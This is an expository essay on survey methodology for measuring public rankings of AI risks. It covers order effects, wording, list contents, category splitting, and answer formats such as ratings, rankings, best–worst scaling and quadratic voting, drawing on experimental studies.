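The order of the answers matters too. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, argued that people who read a list should favour the early items. They reasoned that the first few items set the standard for the rest and get more thought, and that people's minds are cluttered by the time they reach the later ones. Many people also "satisfice", the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for an acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. A tired respondent who works down a list will stop at the first risk that seems serious enough.

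When an interviewer reads the list aloud, the advantage should shift to the last items, because each new item interrupts people's thoughts about the previous one and the interviewer usually pauses only at the end.

Krosnick and Alwin tested the prediction for written lists in the 1984 General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults. Interviewers showed people a card with 13 qualities that a child might have and asked for the three most desirable. About two-thirds of the sample saw the standard order, and the rest saw it reversed.

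| Quality | Place on standard card | Chose it, standard order | Chose it, reversed order | Rank, standard → reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has good manners | 1 | 26% | 10% | 5 → 11 |
| Is honest | 3 | 66% | 48% | 1 → 1 |
| Has good sense | 5 | 39% | 41% | 2 → 2 |
| Is considerate | 11 | 25% | 40% | 6 → 3 |
| Is a good student | 13 | 7% | 16% | 12 → 7 |

Honesty lost 17 points when it moved down the card, but it stayed first because it had started 27 points ahead, a lead that good manners did not have. The order made almost no difference to the three qualities that people called least important, perhaps because they knew the list by then and had already removed three items from it.

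People were not assigned to the two cards entirely at random, and those who saw the standard order were better educated. Krosnick and Alwin think this probably made the effect look smaller than it was, because they found the effect was strongest among people with less education and smaller vocabularies.

The prediction for spoken lists has been less accurate. In Chen and colleagues' telephone surveys, respondents leaned towards the last answer on all six questions with two answers, significantly so on two of them, by 13 and 15 points. But they leaned towards an earlier answer on all ten questions with three answers, which surprised the researchers. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007) note that past studies of two-answer questions had found an advantage for the first option, the last, or neither. A survey of AI risks that shows a dozen items on a screen is closer to the General Social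 Survey card than to a spoken list, so an advantage for items at the top is a reasonable worry.

### Naming one hazard in the instructions

People can also pick up a cue before the first question. Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency asked Timmons and colleagues to measure how worried the public was about electromagnetic fields from phones and masts. There is no scientific evidence that these fields harm health. The researchers suspected that a survey about them would itself make people more worried.

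Researchers randomly divided a nationally representative sample of 800 adults into three groups. One group read that the questions were about "different environmental risks". The second group's instructions mentioned "electromagnetic fields (EMFs) and other environmental risks", and the third group's mentioned "carbon monoxide and other environmental risks". Everyone then rated each of the same seven hazards from 1 to 7 on how likely they were to be exposed to harmful levels, how severe the effects would be, how it made them feel, and how often they thought or talked about it.

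Naming electromagnetic fields in the instructions raised their ratings. Among respondents who received those instructions, 40% put their chance of harmful exposure above the midpoint of the scale, compared with 28% of those whose instructions named carbon monoxide. For severity, the figures were 44% and 36%. The difference from the group with neutral instructions was smaller and statistically significant only for the likelihood of exposure.

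When carbon monoxide was named, people rated the other hazards lower, especially for severity, but did not rate carbon monoxide higher. The lower ratings for the other hazards came from an exploratory analysis, so that finding needs replication. Timmons and colleagues suggest that people either already had firm views about carbon monoxide because it was familiar, or used it as a frightening standard that made the other hazards look mild. The experiment could not separate these explanations because the more familiar hazard was also the one people considered more dangerous. Under either explanation, the named hazard rose relative to the others.

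Participants also divided an imaginary €100 million among four of the hazards. Electromagnetic fields received 18.6% on average under neutral instructions and 21.6% when the instructions named them. Carbon monoxide's share stayed at about 21%, so electromagnetic fields moved above it, although the gap between them was small enough to be chance. Across all groups, these two hazards were the lowest priorities, well behind lead in drinking water at 32%. Changing a few words in the instructions could plausibly reorder the lowest priorities, but probably not the highest.

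If AI risks behave the same way, a questionnaire titled "Public views on loss of control and other AI risks" would inflate concern about loss of control, which is unfamiliar to most people. A title that named job loss instead might leave concern about job loss unchanged and lower concern about the other risks. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on AI, though it would be cheap.

### Wording that changes the question

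The largest effects come from wording that changes what people are judging. Since the 1930s, pollsters have asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country today. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, suspected that this question understated concern about global or future problems. In September 2009, during a deep economic slump, they randomly gave 906 people one of four versions of the question and recorded the first problem each person named.

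| Wording | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or environment |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% |
| Most serious future problem for the world "if nothing is done to stop it" | 10% | 25% |

The environment went from almost no mentions to first place. Yeager and colleagues found a similar shift in a telephone survey of 1,005 people, where the economy fell from 54% to 16% and the environment rose from 2% to 21%. In their third experiment, changing only "important" to "serious" in the traditional question made little difference.

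The phrase "if nothing is done to stop it" is meant for optimists, who may consider a problem extremely serious but expect society to solve it, and so would not name it as a future problem without that condition. Adding the condition changes the question, and neither ranking is an artefact. The traditional wording asks what is hurting the country now, while the longest version asks what people most want to prevent. About three-quarters of the telephone sample wanted the government to put "a lot" or "a great deal" of effort into problems of the second kind.

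A similar change in wording would probably raise the ranking of loss of control over AI. Respondents can hardly name it as the most important problem that AI is causing in the country today, and many may assume that engineers will deal with it. Asking what AI could do if nobody acts would remove both obstacles. Anyone comparing two polls on AI risks should therefore check that they ask about the same time frame and place before concluding that opinion has changed.

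Adding detail can also change a question. In the Slingshot Strategies *Focus Poll* (2026), people were sceptical of AI in war when the question was abstract, but a plurality supported it when the question described the American military using AI to find targets in Iran. The second question also included an argument for using AI, which was that it had helped to identify over 2,000 targets at a pace otherwise impossible.

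Researchers often guess wrong about which way added information will shift people's answers. When Chen and colleagues told respondents that economists expected a cap-and-trade system to lead companies to the cheapest way of cutting emissions, support for it fell from 62% to 49%. The labels on a scale can also change answers. In three experiments about how much people, businesses and governments were doing about global warming, the share answering "a little" was 9 to 14 points higher when the answers above it were "a lot" and "a moderate amount" than when they were "quite a bit" and "some". The percentage of people who say they are "very concerned" about an AI risk may likewise depend on the next label down.

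### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

The best-known experiments on AI risk concern what people read before they answer. Critics of the debate about human extinction often argue that it distracts the public from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in 2024, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

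Three groups of participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how significant they would be.

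The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed the average rating, compared with the control group. An asterisk marks effects that remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
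| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made catastrophe seem more plausible, and in the first experiment they made immediate harms seem more plausible too. The only sign that they distracted people from immediate harms was a fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of those harms, which narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In all groups, people considered AI both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

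This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people dismiss bias or misinformation. It is weaker evidence about rankings, because ratings can all rise together, but one risk can move up a ranking only if another moves down. If the headlines raise a woman's rating of loss of control from 5 to 8 and her rating of job loss from 6 to 7, she is more worried about job loss than before, but it falls from first to second in a forced ranking. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants for rankings, but the article reports only the ratings. On capability and likelihood, immediate harms were far enough ahead that a small shift would probably not have changed the order. On impact, people rated the two kinds of risk about equally, so even a small shift might have changed it.

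The experiments also do not settle whether talk of extinction distracts institutions. Parliamentary time and research budgets are limited, so dividing them among risks is more like ranking the risks than rating each one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, regulation and the political agenda. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looked at public and political attention and found the distraction claim largely unsupported, since attention to immediate concerns had held steady or grown. That is somewhat reassuring, but attention to present harms might have grown faster without the debate about extinction.

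The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went further than the data when it concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

A newer experiment suggests that a text's content matters more than its style. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans seven or eight pages to read about either language models or recommendation systems. Half of these readers saw versions that described the systems in human terms, such as "how they think", and the rest saw versions with phrases such as "the mechanisms behind them" instead. Another group read an unedited "Doomsday" packet about catastrophic risks. In total, 815 people passed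 the reading tests and answered questions before and after reading.

Human-sounding language made little or no difference. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including fear of losing control. But the 97 people who read the Doomsday packet came to view AI's effect on society much more negatively and became less confident in safety testing. Their expectations about AI replacing human workers hardly changed, and the result for loss of control was inconclusive, even though that topic was much closer to the packet's subject.

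Participants answered different questions about safety testing before and after reading, in a fixed order, so some of the change in their answers may come from the questions rather than the reading. Hou and colleagues also varied only what people read beforehand, so they did not test whether "loss of control over AI" would rank higher or lower under another name.

### Which messages move people

Campaigners also test wording, but to find out what will make people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Participants saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was one of the two weakest themes for most demographic groups, though it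 came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This result does not show how the public ranks AI risks. The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they measured what would move people to act. The same paper cites polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. A father may think extinction would be the worst outcome and still be readier to sign a petition about chatbots and children, because he can picture the harm and knows what he wants done about it.

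Their results also show how much a theme's performance can depend on one message. Mental health did badly mainly because of a message from someone who said an AI therapist had made them doubt what was real. People picked the theme's other messages as best about as often as worst. Because each theme had only three messages, the poor result for existential risk could partly reflect the particular messages the researchers wrote, although the result was consistent across groups, which suggests a more general problem.

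FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults. Most participants read a short message about AI, usually about bias, and a control group read nothing. Describing AI as an "echo" of society's biases had little effect by itself, but when the message also described AI as echoing the interests of powerful people, agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 6.5% higher than in the control group. The fieldwork ran from July 2022 to March 2023, so much of it predates most people's first use of a chatbot.

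The first FrameWorks survey also asked people to rank bias in AI against five other problems, including misinformation and cybersecurity. The rankings could have shown whether a message about bias leads people to rank it higher, but the published results cover only people's understanding of AI. People could agree more strongly that biased AI causes harm and still rank it last.

Campaigners also use order deliberately. After focus groups in summer 2026, Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommended a story that starts with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moves on to emerging ones such as an AI model escaping its test environment, and ends with catastrophe. A questionnaire that happened to use the same order might make catastrophe more persuasive than if it came first.

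### What randomising the order does

Most careful surveys now shuffle their questions and lists. Shuffling spreads order effects across respondents, so that no risk always has the best position. It does not prevent these effects, although FrameWorks said it shuffled "to prevent order effects".

Suppose half the sample answers question A first and the other half answers it after question B. If a is the share who say yes when A comes first, and b is the share who say yes when it comes second, the combined result is

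(a + b)/2 = a + (b − a)/2,

which still contains half of the order effect. In the Cold War experiment, a was 37% and b was 73%, so pooling two equal halves gives 55%, a figure that describes neither group.

In Yeager and colleagues' telephone survey, everyone answered both versions of the question about the most important problem, half in each order. The Associated Press, which co-sponsored the survey, published figures that combined the two orders. Yeager and colleagues used only the version each person answered first, so that answering one version could not affect answers to the other. Their percentages therefore differ from the published ones.

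Averaging the results from different versions of a list is fair if every item gains equally from a good position, but some items gain more than others. On the General Social Survey card, moving from the bottom to the top raised good manners by 16 points and being a good student by 10. Good manners ranked fifth in one version and eleventh in the other, and averaging the two puts it seventh. Reversing a list also leaves the middle items in the middle, so they never appear at the top. A full shuffle solves that, but it cannot make people pay equal attention to every item.

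Shuffling also can't average out the effects of things that are the same for every respondent, such as the survey's title, the sponsor's name, an opening section on elections or the week's news about layoffs. Timmons and colleagues randomised the order of both the hazards and the rating questions, but the instructions still changed the answers.

Randomisation is still worth doing because it lets the analyst measure the effect of question order. If the survey records the order each person saw, the analyst can compare answers about a risk when it came first with answers when it came later. Chen and colleagues similarly advise researchers who are unsure about wording to randomly assign several versions and report the average along with the differences.

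Using only each respondent's first rating prevents earlier ratings from influencing the ranking, but it reduces precision. If 1,000 people rate eight risks in random order, only about 125 rate any given risk first. The margin of error on a percentage from those 125 is about 9 points, compared with 3 for the whole sample. A ranking of eight risks based on first ratings may therefore be too noisy to separate the middle risks, and an organiser who wants one needs a bigger sample or a shorter list.

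## Experiments on the list of risks offered and the form of the answer

The experiments suggest that the contents of the list can change a ranking more than the form of the answer does. Rating and ranking tend to produce similar overall orders, but people who see a risk on a list may choose it many times more often than people who have to think of it themselves. Shuffling the list gives every risk on it a fair position but doesn't correct for risks that the organisers left out.

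### Risks that people choose only when they see them

The sociologists Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott reported in *Science* in 1987 that when people were offered a list of national problems, a majority chose problems that almost nobody volunteered in answer to an open question. Good Authority, a political science publication, describes a 1986 survey in which only 1% of respondents volunteered the invention of the computer as the most important event or change of the past 50 years, but 30% chose it from a list. In an earlier experiment by Schuman and Stanley Presser, 62% picked "to think for themselves" from a list of things children should learn to prepare for life. Without the list, only 5% gave an answer of that kind.

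There are at least three possible explanations for the difference. The list may remind people of something they care about but had forgotten, in which case the closed question is better. It may also show them what sort of answer counts. Someone asked for an important event may think only of wars and assassinations until she sees an invention on the list. Or she may have had a different answer in mind and dropped it because it wasn't listed, in which case the open question is better. We can't tell these explanations apart from the difference in percentages alone.

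Organisers often add an "other" box to get the benefits of both open and closed questions, but this rarely works. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center asked American voters which issue had mattered most to their vote. One version was open, and the other offered five issues but let people volunteer something else. The economy led in both, with 35% in the open version and 58% in the closed one. Answers outside the five issues made up 43% in the open version but only 8% in the closed one.

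In his 2008 book *Method and Meaning in Polls and Surveys*, Schuman attributes this to respondents feeling strongly constrained to stay within the question's framework, even when the interviewer encourages them to offer an alternative. An "other" box also takes more effort to use, because people have to remember an unlisted risk, decide that it ranks above everything on the list, and type it in. Their answers are then scattered over many different risks, so each risk looks negligible in the results.

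People may also underestimate how much a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested this in 1978 with a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. With the full diagram, people assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". When the researchers removed several branches, that share should have risen to about 47%, because the missing causes now belonged under "other", but it rose to only 14%. If a list of AI risks omits loss of control, respondents will probably give "other risks" too little weight.

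Lists can also go out of date. Schuman and Presser wrote a closed question about national problems shortly before the severe American winter of 1977, when fuel ran short. About a fifth of people who got the open version named food or energy shortages. The closed list didn't include shortages, and almost nobody who got it volunteered them. A list of AI risks written before a major incident could miss the public's new main concern in the same way, and researchers would see little sign of this in the results.

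Leaving a compromise answer out of a poll can change the order of the answers that remain. Good Authority compares two polls about the 2009 arrest of Henry Louis Gates, a Harvard professor, by a police officer named Crowley. When "both" was offered as an answer, 29% blamed both men and 11% blamed Crowley. When it wasn't, 10% still said "both", but 25% blamed Crowley. These were separate polls rather than a split ballot, so other differences may have contributed. But a poll that asks whether governments should focus on AI's present harms or on future catastrophes could well mislead if it leaves out "both equally".

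### What open questions miss

An open question avoids these problems, but it measures what comes to mind, so it can miss things people care about. Bond and colleagues' participants forgot many of their own objectives. Few people named the environment until Yeager and colleagues asked about the world's future.

The polls that Yeager and colleagues began with show how closely open answers can follow events. In surveys by CBS News and the *New York Times*, the share of people naming the economy or unemployment rose from 24% in January 2008 to 61% a year later, as the financial crisis took hold. The share naming the environment never rose above 3% between 2007 and late 2009. In their own experiments, Yeager and colleagues got nearly identical results when they counted every problem people mentioned, which suggests that the economy did not crowd out other answers just because the poll analysis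 used only the first problem each person named.

*Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (Geer, 1991) used an experiment to test whether answers to open questions reflect the concerns that matter to people, and found that on balance they do. This is compatible with the evidence on forgetting, because people may leave out some important concerns even if those they mention are usually important to them. If many people volunteer job loss, that is good evidence that they care about it, whereas few people volunteering loss of control is much weaker evidence that they don't.

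Open questions also take more work to answer and to analyse. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) notes that they can burden respondents more than short closed questions, and so lead them to skip the question or make little effort. Analysts have to sort the answers into categories before comparing them. If someone writes "AI taking over", a coder has to decide whether this means that machines will take people's jobs or that they will escape human control. With a few hundred answers like that, the coder's choices could determine which of the two risks ranks higher.

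But open and closed questions don't always produce different rankings. A split-ballot experiment in a large 2001 web survey asked people for the most critical problem facing the internet. The closed versions produced higher percentages for the problems that appeared in both forms, while the open version produced more varied answers and more blank or unusable ones. The ranking of the problems did not differ significantly between the forms.

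A sensible way to write the list is to ask an open question in a pilot survey and use the answers. Schuman and Presser did this with a question about what people value in a job. The open and closed results moved closer together, though they still didn't match. For AI risks, a pilot may not be enough, because people can leave out the same unfamiliar risk in the pilot as in the main survey. The organisers would need to add some risks from other sources, such as incident reports and the technical literature, and record where each one came from.

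### Stories as a way to jog the memory

Stories are another way, besides lists, to help people think of more risks. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, participants had to describe at least two good and two bad uses of a healthcare AI system, such as one that infers stress from a video of someone's face. The researchers randomly divided 45 people into three groups of 15. One group started straight away. Another first read two short stories about the system, one happy and one unhappy. The third explored such stories in a discussion with experts simulated by a language model. Two coders then sorted the harms participants described into 17 kinds.

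| | No story | Story | Story and discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms described | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Kinds of harm, out of 17 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Share in the three most common kinds | 79% | 61% | 43% |
| Entropy | 2.33 | 2.93 | 3.70 |

Entropy here is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers in each kind. The groups described similar numbers of harms, so the stories mostly changed which harms people thought of.

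The stories had less effect on the top of the ranking. In all three groups, damage to health or well-being came first, loss of a service or benefit second and violations of privacy third, though their lead over other harms shrank. Most of the additional harms had only a few mentions each. Economic loss, for example, went from none without a story to five with a story and discussion. If this pattern holds elsewhere, prompting people's memories is more useful for making sure a list is complete than for deciding what belongs at the top.

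The study was small and its participants were unusual. Most came from university mailing lists and community forums, most had technical backgrounds, and all needed some prior interest or coursework in AI ethics. People who had never thought about the ethics of AI might benefit more from a story, or might just repeat it. The coders also agreed only moderately about which kind of harm an answer described, with a kappa of 0.44 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

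The paper reports overwhelming statistical significance, with t-statistics in the hundreds, which is implausible for a sample of 45 people. The analysis appears to have treated repeated resamples of the same answers as new data. The increase in entropy is large enough to take seriously, but the test doesn't show how likely it is to recur.

The discussion is also hard to interpret, because it took extra time and the simulated experts could suggest harms themselves. The group that only read stories is a cleaner test of storytelling, but stories have a milder form of the same problem as lists, because someone has to choose them. A story about a patient whose culture the software misunderstands will lead people to think of cultural harms, and one about a hacked insulin pump would presumably lead them to think of security.

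### Splitting a category makes it weigh more

Organisers who want to include the misuse of AI must decide whether to list "misuse" as one item or to list scams, deepfakes and bioweapons separately. Splitting an item can change a Borda or plurality ranking even if nobody's opinion changes, but it can also change people's opinions.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained the psychological effect in 1994 with support theory. On their account, people judge the probability of a description rather than of the event it describes, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has some support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

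P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If A is a category that consists of two separate parts, A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Naming the parts, or "unpacking" the category, reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes the others more vivid.

In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, Stanford undergraduates judged how likely it was that a randomly chosen American death had various causes.

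| Category | Judged as a whole | Judged in parts | Sum of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | 58% | heart disease 22%, cancer 18%, other 33% | 73% |
| Unnatural causes | 32% | accident 32%, homicide 10%, other 11% | 53% |

Students' estimates for the parts added up to 126% of all deaths. The estimate for accidents alone was as high as the estimate for all unnatural causes when students judged those causes as a single category.

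Suppose someone's support is 4 for job loss, 3 for misuse and 3 for loss of control. Job loss leads with 4/10, or 40%, and misuse gets 30%. If a survey lists scams, deepfakes and bioweapons instead of misuse, and the person's support for them is 2, 1.5 and 1, they add up to 4.5. Together they get 4.5/11.5, or 39%, and overtake job loss, which falls to 35%. The total support for the parts is 1.5 times the support for the whole, which is within the range of the students' judgments about deaths.

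Tversky and Koehler's theory is about likelihood, so it applies most directly to surveys that ask which AI harm is most likely. A similar effect seems to occur with spending. In another experiment, people would pay more for insurance that covered hospital stays for "any disease or accident" than for insurance that covered them for "any reason", although the second policy covers everything the first does.

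Craig Fox and colleagues later described another mechanism, called partition dependence. People start by dividing probability equally among the categories in front of them, then adjust too little for what they know. Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich (2003) showed this with two questions about the weather. Asking for the probability that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two cases, that it will be or it won't, and so a starting point of 1/2. Asking for the probability that the hottest day next week will be Sunday suggests seven cases, one for each day, and so a starting point of 1/7. People gave lower probabilities for the second question, although both have the same correct answer.

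A simple version of the model is

judged share = α/n + (1 − α)p,

where n is the number of categories, p is the share a person would give after careful thought, and α is how strongly the equal division pulls on her answer. Suppose a list contains job loss, misuse, bias and loss of control, she thinks each deserves 25%, and α is 0.4. If misuse becomes three items, there are now six items, and the equal division gives those three half of the total. Her share for misuse becomes 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 25% = 35%, while each of the other risks falls to about 22%.

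The misuse category has gained, but each of its three parts has only about 12%. Misuse will therefore rank first if a report adds the parts together, while the parts will take the last three places if they are listed separately. The organisers should decide before the survey which level of detail they will report, and describe all the risks at roughly that level.

Fox, Rebecca Ratner and Daniel Lieb (2005) found the same tendency when people divided money among options. In the Irish survey on environmental hazards, equal shares of the imaginary budget would have been 25% each, and the average shares ranged only from about 19% to 32%. People may have thought the four hazards deserved similar amounts, but a pull towards equal shares would produce the same result.

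Unpacking a category doesn't always increase the weight people give it. Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that people judged death from disease less likely when the description listed pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis before "any other disease" than when it mentioned only disease. The listed diseases don't come to mind first, and naming them seems to have drawn attention away from more common ones such as cancer. "Misuse of AI, such as bioweapons" might therefore rank lower on likelihood than plain "misuse", though it would probably rank higher on severity.

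### Whether any list can produce a ranking

Schuman and Scott, quoted in Moore's *What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us (Or Not!)* (2012), concluded from their experiments that researchers should give up hope of measuring even "the absolute ranking of preferences" with survey questions. They recommended describing changes over time and differences between social groups instead. On this view, a survey can't show that the public ranks loss of control third, but it may show that concern about it has risen since last year or is higher among older people.

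Eleanor Singer, another survey researcher, objected that this was only a limited defence of surveys, because a change over time still depends on a particular way of measuring it, and it is difficult to keep every part of the procedure the same for years. Schuman replied that hundreds of experiments had found relationships to be much more robust than overall percentages. Moore's own practical complaint is that the press and politicians will use the percentages whatever scholars recommend, so survey researchers should help pollsters make them as realistic as possible.

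Schuman's advice suits an organisation that only wants to follow public opinion about AI, but it doesn't help a government that has to divide a budget among risks this year. The evidence also doesn't justify abandoning rankings entirely, since open and closed questions produced much the same order in the 2001 web survey. The experiments do rule out reporting "the public's top AI risk" without the list people chose from. A survey can support a claim such as "Of these eight risks, people most often chose job loss".

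Moore also describes two polls about bicycle lanes in New York that show why organisers should let people say they have no opinion. One gave people an argument on each side and asked which was closer to their view. It reported 59% in favour, 35% against and 7% unengaged. The other used neutral wording, let people say they had no opinion either way, and measured how strongly they felt. It reported 23% in favour and 21% against, and classed the other 56% as having no meaningful opinion. Because the wording also differed, the whole gap can't be attributed to the extra answer. Meaningful opinions may be even rarer on a risk such as an AI system escaping human control, which most people have never seen happen, than on bicycle lanes, which New Yorkers can see.

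### Ratings against rankings

Once the list of risks is fixed, the organisers have to choose how people will respond to it. The common answer formats measure different things and tend to produce different errors.

| Form of answer | What it records | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Rating every risk | How much each risk worries a person | Giving most risks the same high score |
| Full ranking | The order of all the risks | Ordering the risks arbitrarily |
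| Top-three picks | Which risks a person puts above the rest | Stopping near the top of the list |
| Best–worst scaling | The most and least important risk in each small set | Forcing a choice between risks that seem equal |
| Pairwise choice | The more important of two risks | Relying on the most obvious difference |
| Quadratic voting | How strongly a person feels about each risk relative to the others | Misunderstanding or mismanaging the budget |

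Duane Alwin and Jon Krosnick (1985) compared ratings with rankings in the 1980 General Social Survey, using a list of 13 qualities of a child. Some respondents rated the importance of each quality. Others picked the most and least desirable ones, which gave a partial ranking. Averaged over the sample, the two methods put the qualities in a similar order.

The rankings and ratings differed more in which qualities went together. In a ranking, one item can rise only if another falls, so the ranks tend to be negatively correlated whatever people think. If 13 items have equally variable ranks, the average correlation between them has to be −1/12. In ratings, some people give high scores to everything and others give low ones, which pushes the correlations up. A ranking could therefore suggest that people who worry more about extinction worry less about bias, while ratings from the same people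 could suggest that they worry more about bias too. Neither correlation would show whether worrying about one risk makes people worry less about the other.

The usual complaint about ratings is that people don't distinguish between the items. A respondent who gives every AI risk a five out of five may be alarmed by all of them, or may just want to finish the survey. Krosnick and Alwin compared ratings and rankings again in 1988 and found that the two agreed better about relationships between variables once they excluded people who had rated nearly everything the same. People who give every risk the same rating don't affect the order of the average ratings, because they add the same amount to each, but they do affect headlines about how many people are "very concerned".

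Ranking questions force people to distinguish between the risks, but some people rank them at random. In *Addressing Measurement Errors in Ranking Questions for the Social Sciences*, Yuki Atsusaka and Seo-young Silvia Kim asked Americans to rank the importance of their partisan, racial, gender and religious identities, and estimated that about 30% of the answers were random. A random ranking is as complete as a considered one, so an analyst can't identify it by looking for blanks.

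Their remedy combines two features of the survey. The organisers shuffle the items, and they add an "anchor" question that has a correct answer, such as putting four places in order of size. Someone who answers the anchor at random has a 1 in 24 chance of getting it right. If 71% of people get it right and everyone who pays attention succeeds, the share answering at random is about

p = (1 − 0.71) / (1 − 1/24) = 30%.

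If the items are shuffled and people answer the main question at random equally often, the observed average rank of a risk is

(1 − p)r + p(m + 1)/2,

where r is its average rank among the people who paid attention and m is the number of risks. With eight risks, random answers average 4.5. A risk with a true average rank of 2 therefore appears to have 2.75, and one with a true average of 3 appears to have 3.45. They stay in the right order, but the gap between them shrinks by 30%. First-choice shares change too. A risk that only 3% of attentive people put first would appear to have nearly 6%.

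Analysts can recover r by reversing the calculation, but not by shuffling alone. Without shuffling, random answers do more harm, because a person who leaves the list as she found it ranks whatever was at the top first. The correction can't show what inattentive people would have said if they had thought about it. If their views differ from other people's, perhaps because they know less about AI, the corrected ranking describes only part of the public.

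### Picks, small sets and pairs

Asking people for their top three risks is easier than asking them to rank a dozen, but it makes them more likely to stop reading the list early, as the General Social Survey's reversed card suggested. Jolene Smyth and colleagues (2006) compared tick-all-that-apply lists with forms that required a yes or no for each item. People took longer on the yes-or-no forms and chose more items. A respondent may therefore leave a risk unticked because she didn't consider it, rather than because she rejected it.

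Best–worst scaling reduces the amount people have to consider at once. It shows a few items at a time and asks for the most and least important. With four risks, these two answers settle five of the six pairwise comparisons, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. Twelve risks can each appear three times in nine sets of four. The simplest score for a risk is

(times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown.

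*Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* supports best–worst scaling with experiments on ten life values. Trippenbach and colleagues used the method in their 2025 test of messages about AI. A risk that many people pick as best and many others as worst will get a middling combined score, so the organisers should also report the two counts separately.

Best–worst scores only show how the risks compare with one another. The scores can be the same whether everyone considers all 12 risks trivial or all of them catastrophic. Adding a rating question about one or two of the risks would help distinguish these cases.

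Pairwise choice is easier still for the respondent, but it needs many more questions. Twelve risks make 66 pairs, so each person usually sees only some of them, and the analyst has to combine answers from people who saw different pairs. People who simply choose between two options also lean on the most prominent attribute, as in Slovic's highway safety problem, so an organiser who wants to know how to divide money among AI risks should be wary of inferring the split from head-to-head choices.

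### Quadratic voting

None of these forms is good at showing how strongly someone feels compared with other people who hold the same view. Good Authority gives an example from a 1978 poll in Schuman's book. Among people who called gun control their most important issue, about 55% of opponents had written a letter, given money or taken some other action, compared with fewer than 5% of supporters.

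Quadratic voting is meant to measure how strongly people feel. Each person gets a budget of credits to spend on votes, and casting v votes for one risk takes v² credits. One vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and three take 9. With 100 credits, someone can cast ten votes for a single risk or five for each of four risks.

Casting n votes for a risk takes n² credits, so each additional vote takes more credits than the last. Suppose a person cares about job loss, misinformation and loss of control in the proportions 9, 6 and 2, and wants to get the most value from 121 credits. She does best by casting 9, 6 and 2 votes, which take 81 + 36 + 4 = 121 credits. If every vote took one credit, she would do best to use all her credits on job loss, and the result would not show her other concerns.

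Ti-Chung Cheng and colleagues (2021) compared quadratic voting with ordinary rating scales in two randomised experiments with online workers. In one, participants gave their views on social causes and decided how much money to donate to charities working on them. Quadratic votes matched the donations more closely than ratings did, if people had enough credits. Charlotte Cavaillé, Daniel Chen and Karine Van der Straeten compared quadratic voting with agree–disagree scales on political questions. They argue that when politics is polarised, people tend to bunch at the ends of a scale, and that a budget makes them reveal which issues they care about most. Their experiments also suggested that quadratic voting is the better measure of how strongly people hold their views.

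Donations are a somewhat favourable test of quadratic voting, because donors also have to divide a limited amount of money among causes. Quadratic voting may well predict how the public would want to spend an AI safety budget but poorly measure how severe people think each risk is. It also gives everyone the same number of voting credits, so it can't distinguish someone terrified of every risk from someone mildly bothered by all of them.

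The method is also demanding, because people have to compare all the risks and keep track of a cost that rises with every vote. Cheng and colleagues returned to this problem in 2025 with surveys of 6 and 24 options, comparing a plain interface with one that asked people to sort the options into groups before voting. People who sorted first spent more time on each option and seemed to put more of their effort into forming preferences and less into working the controls.

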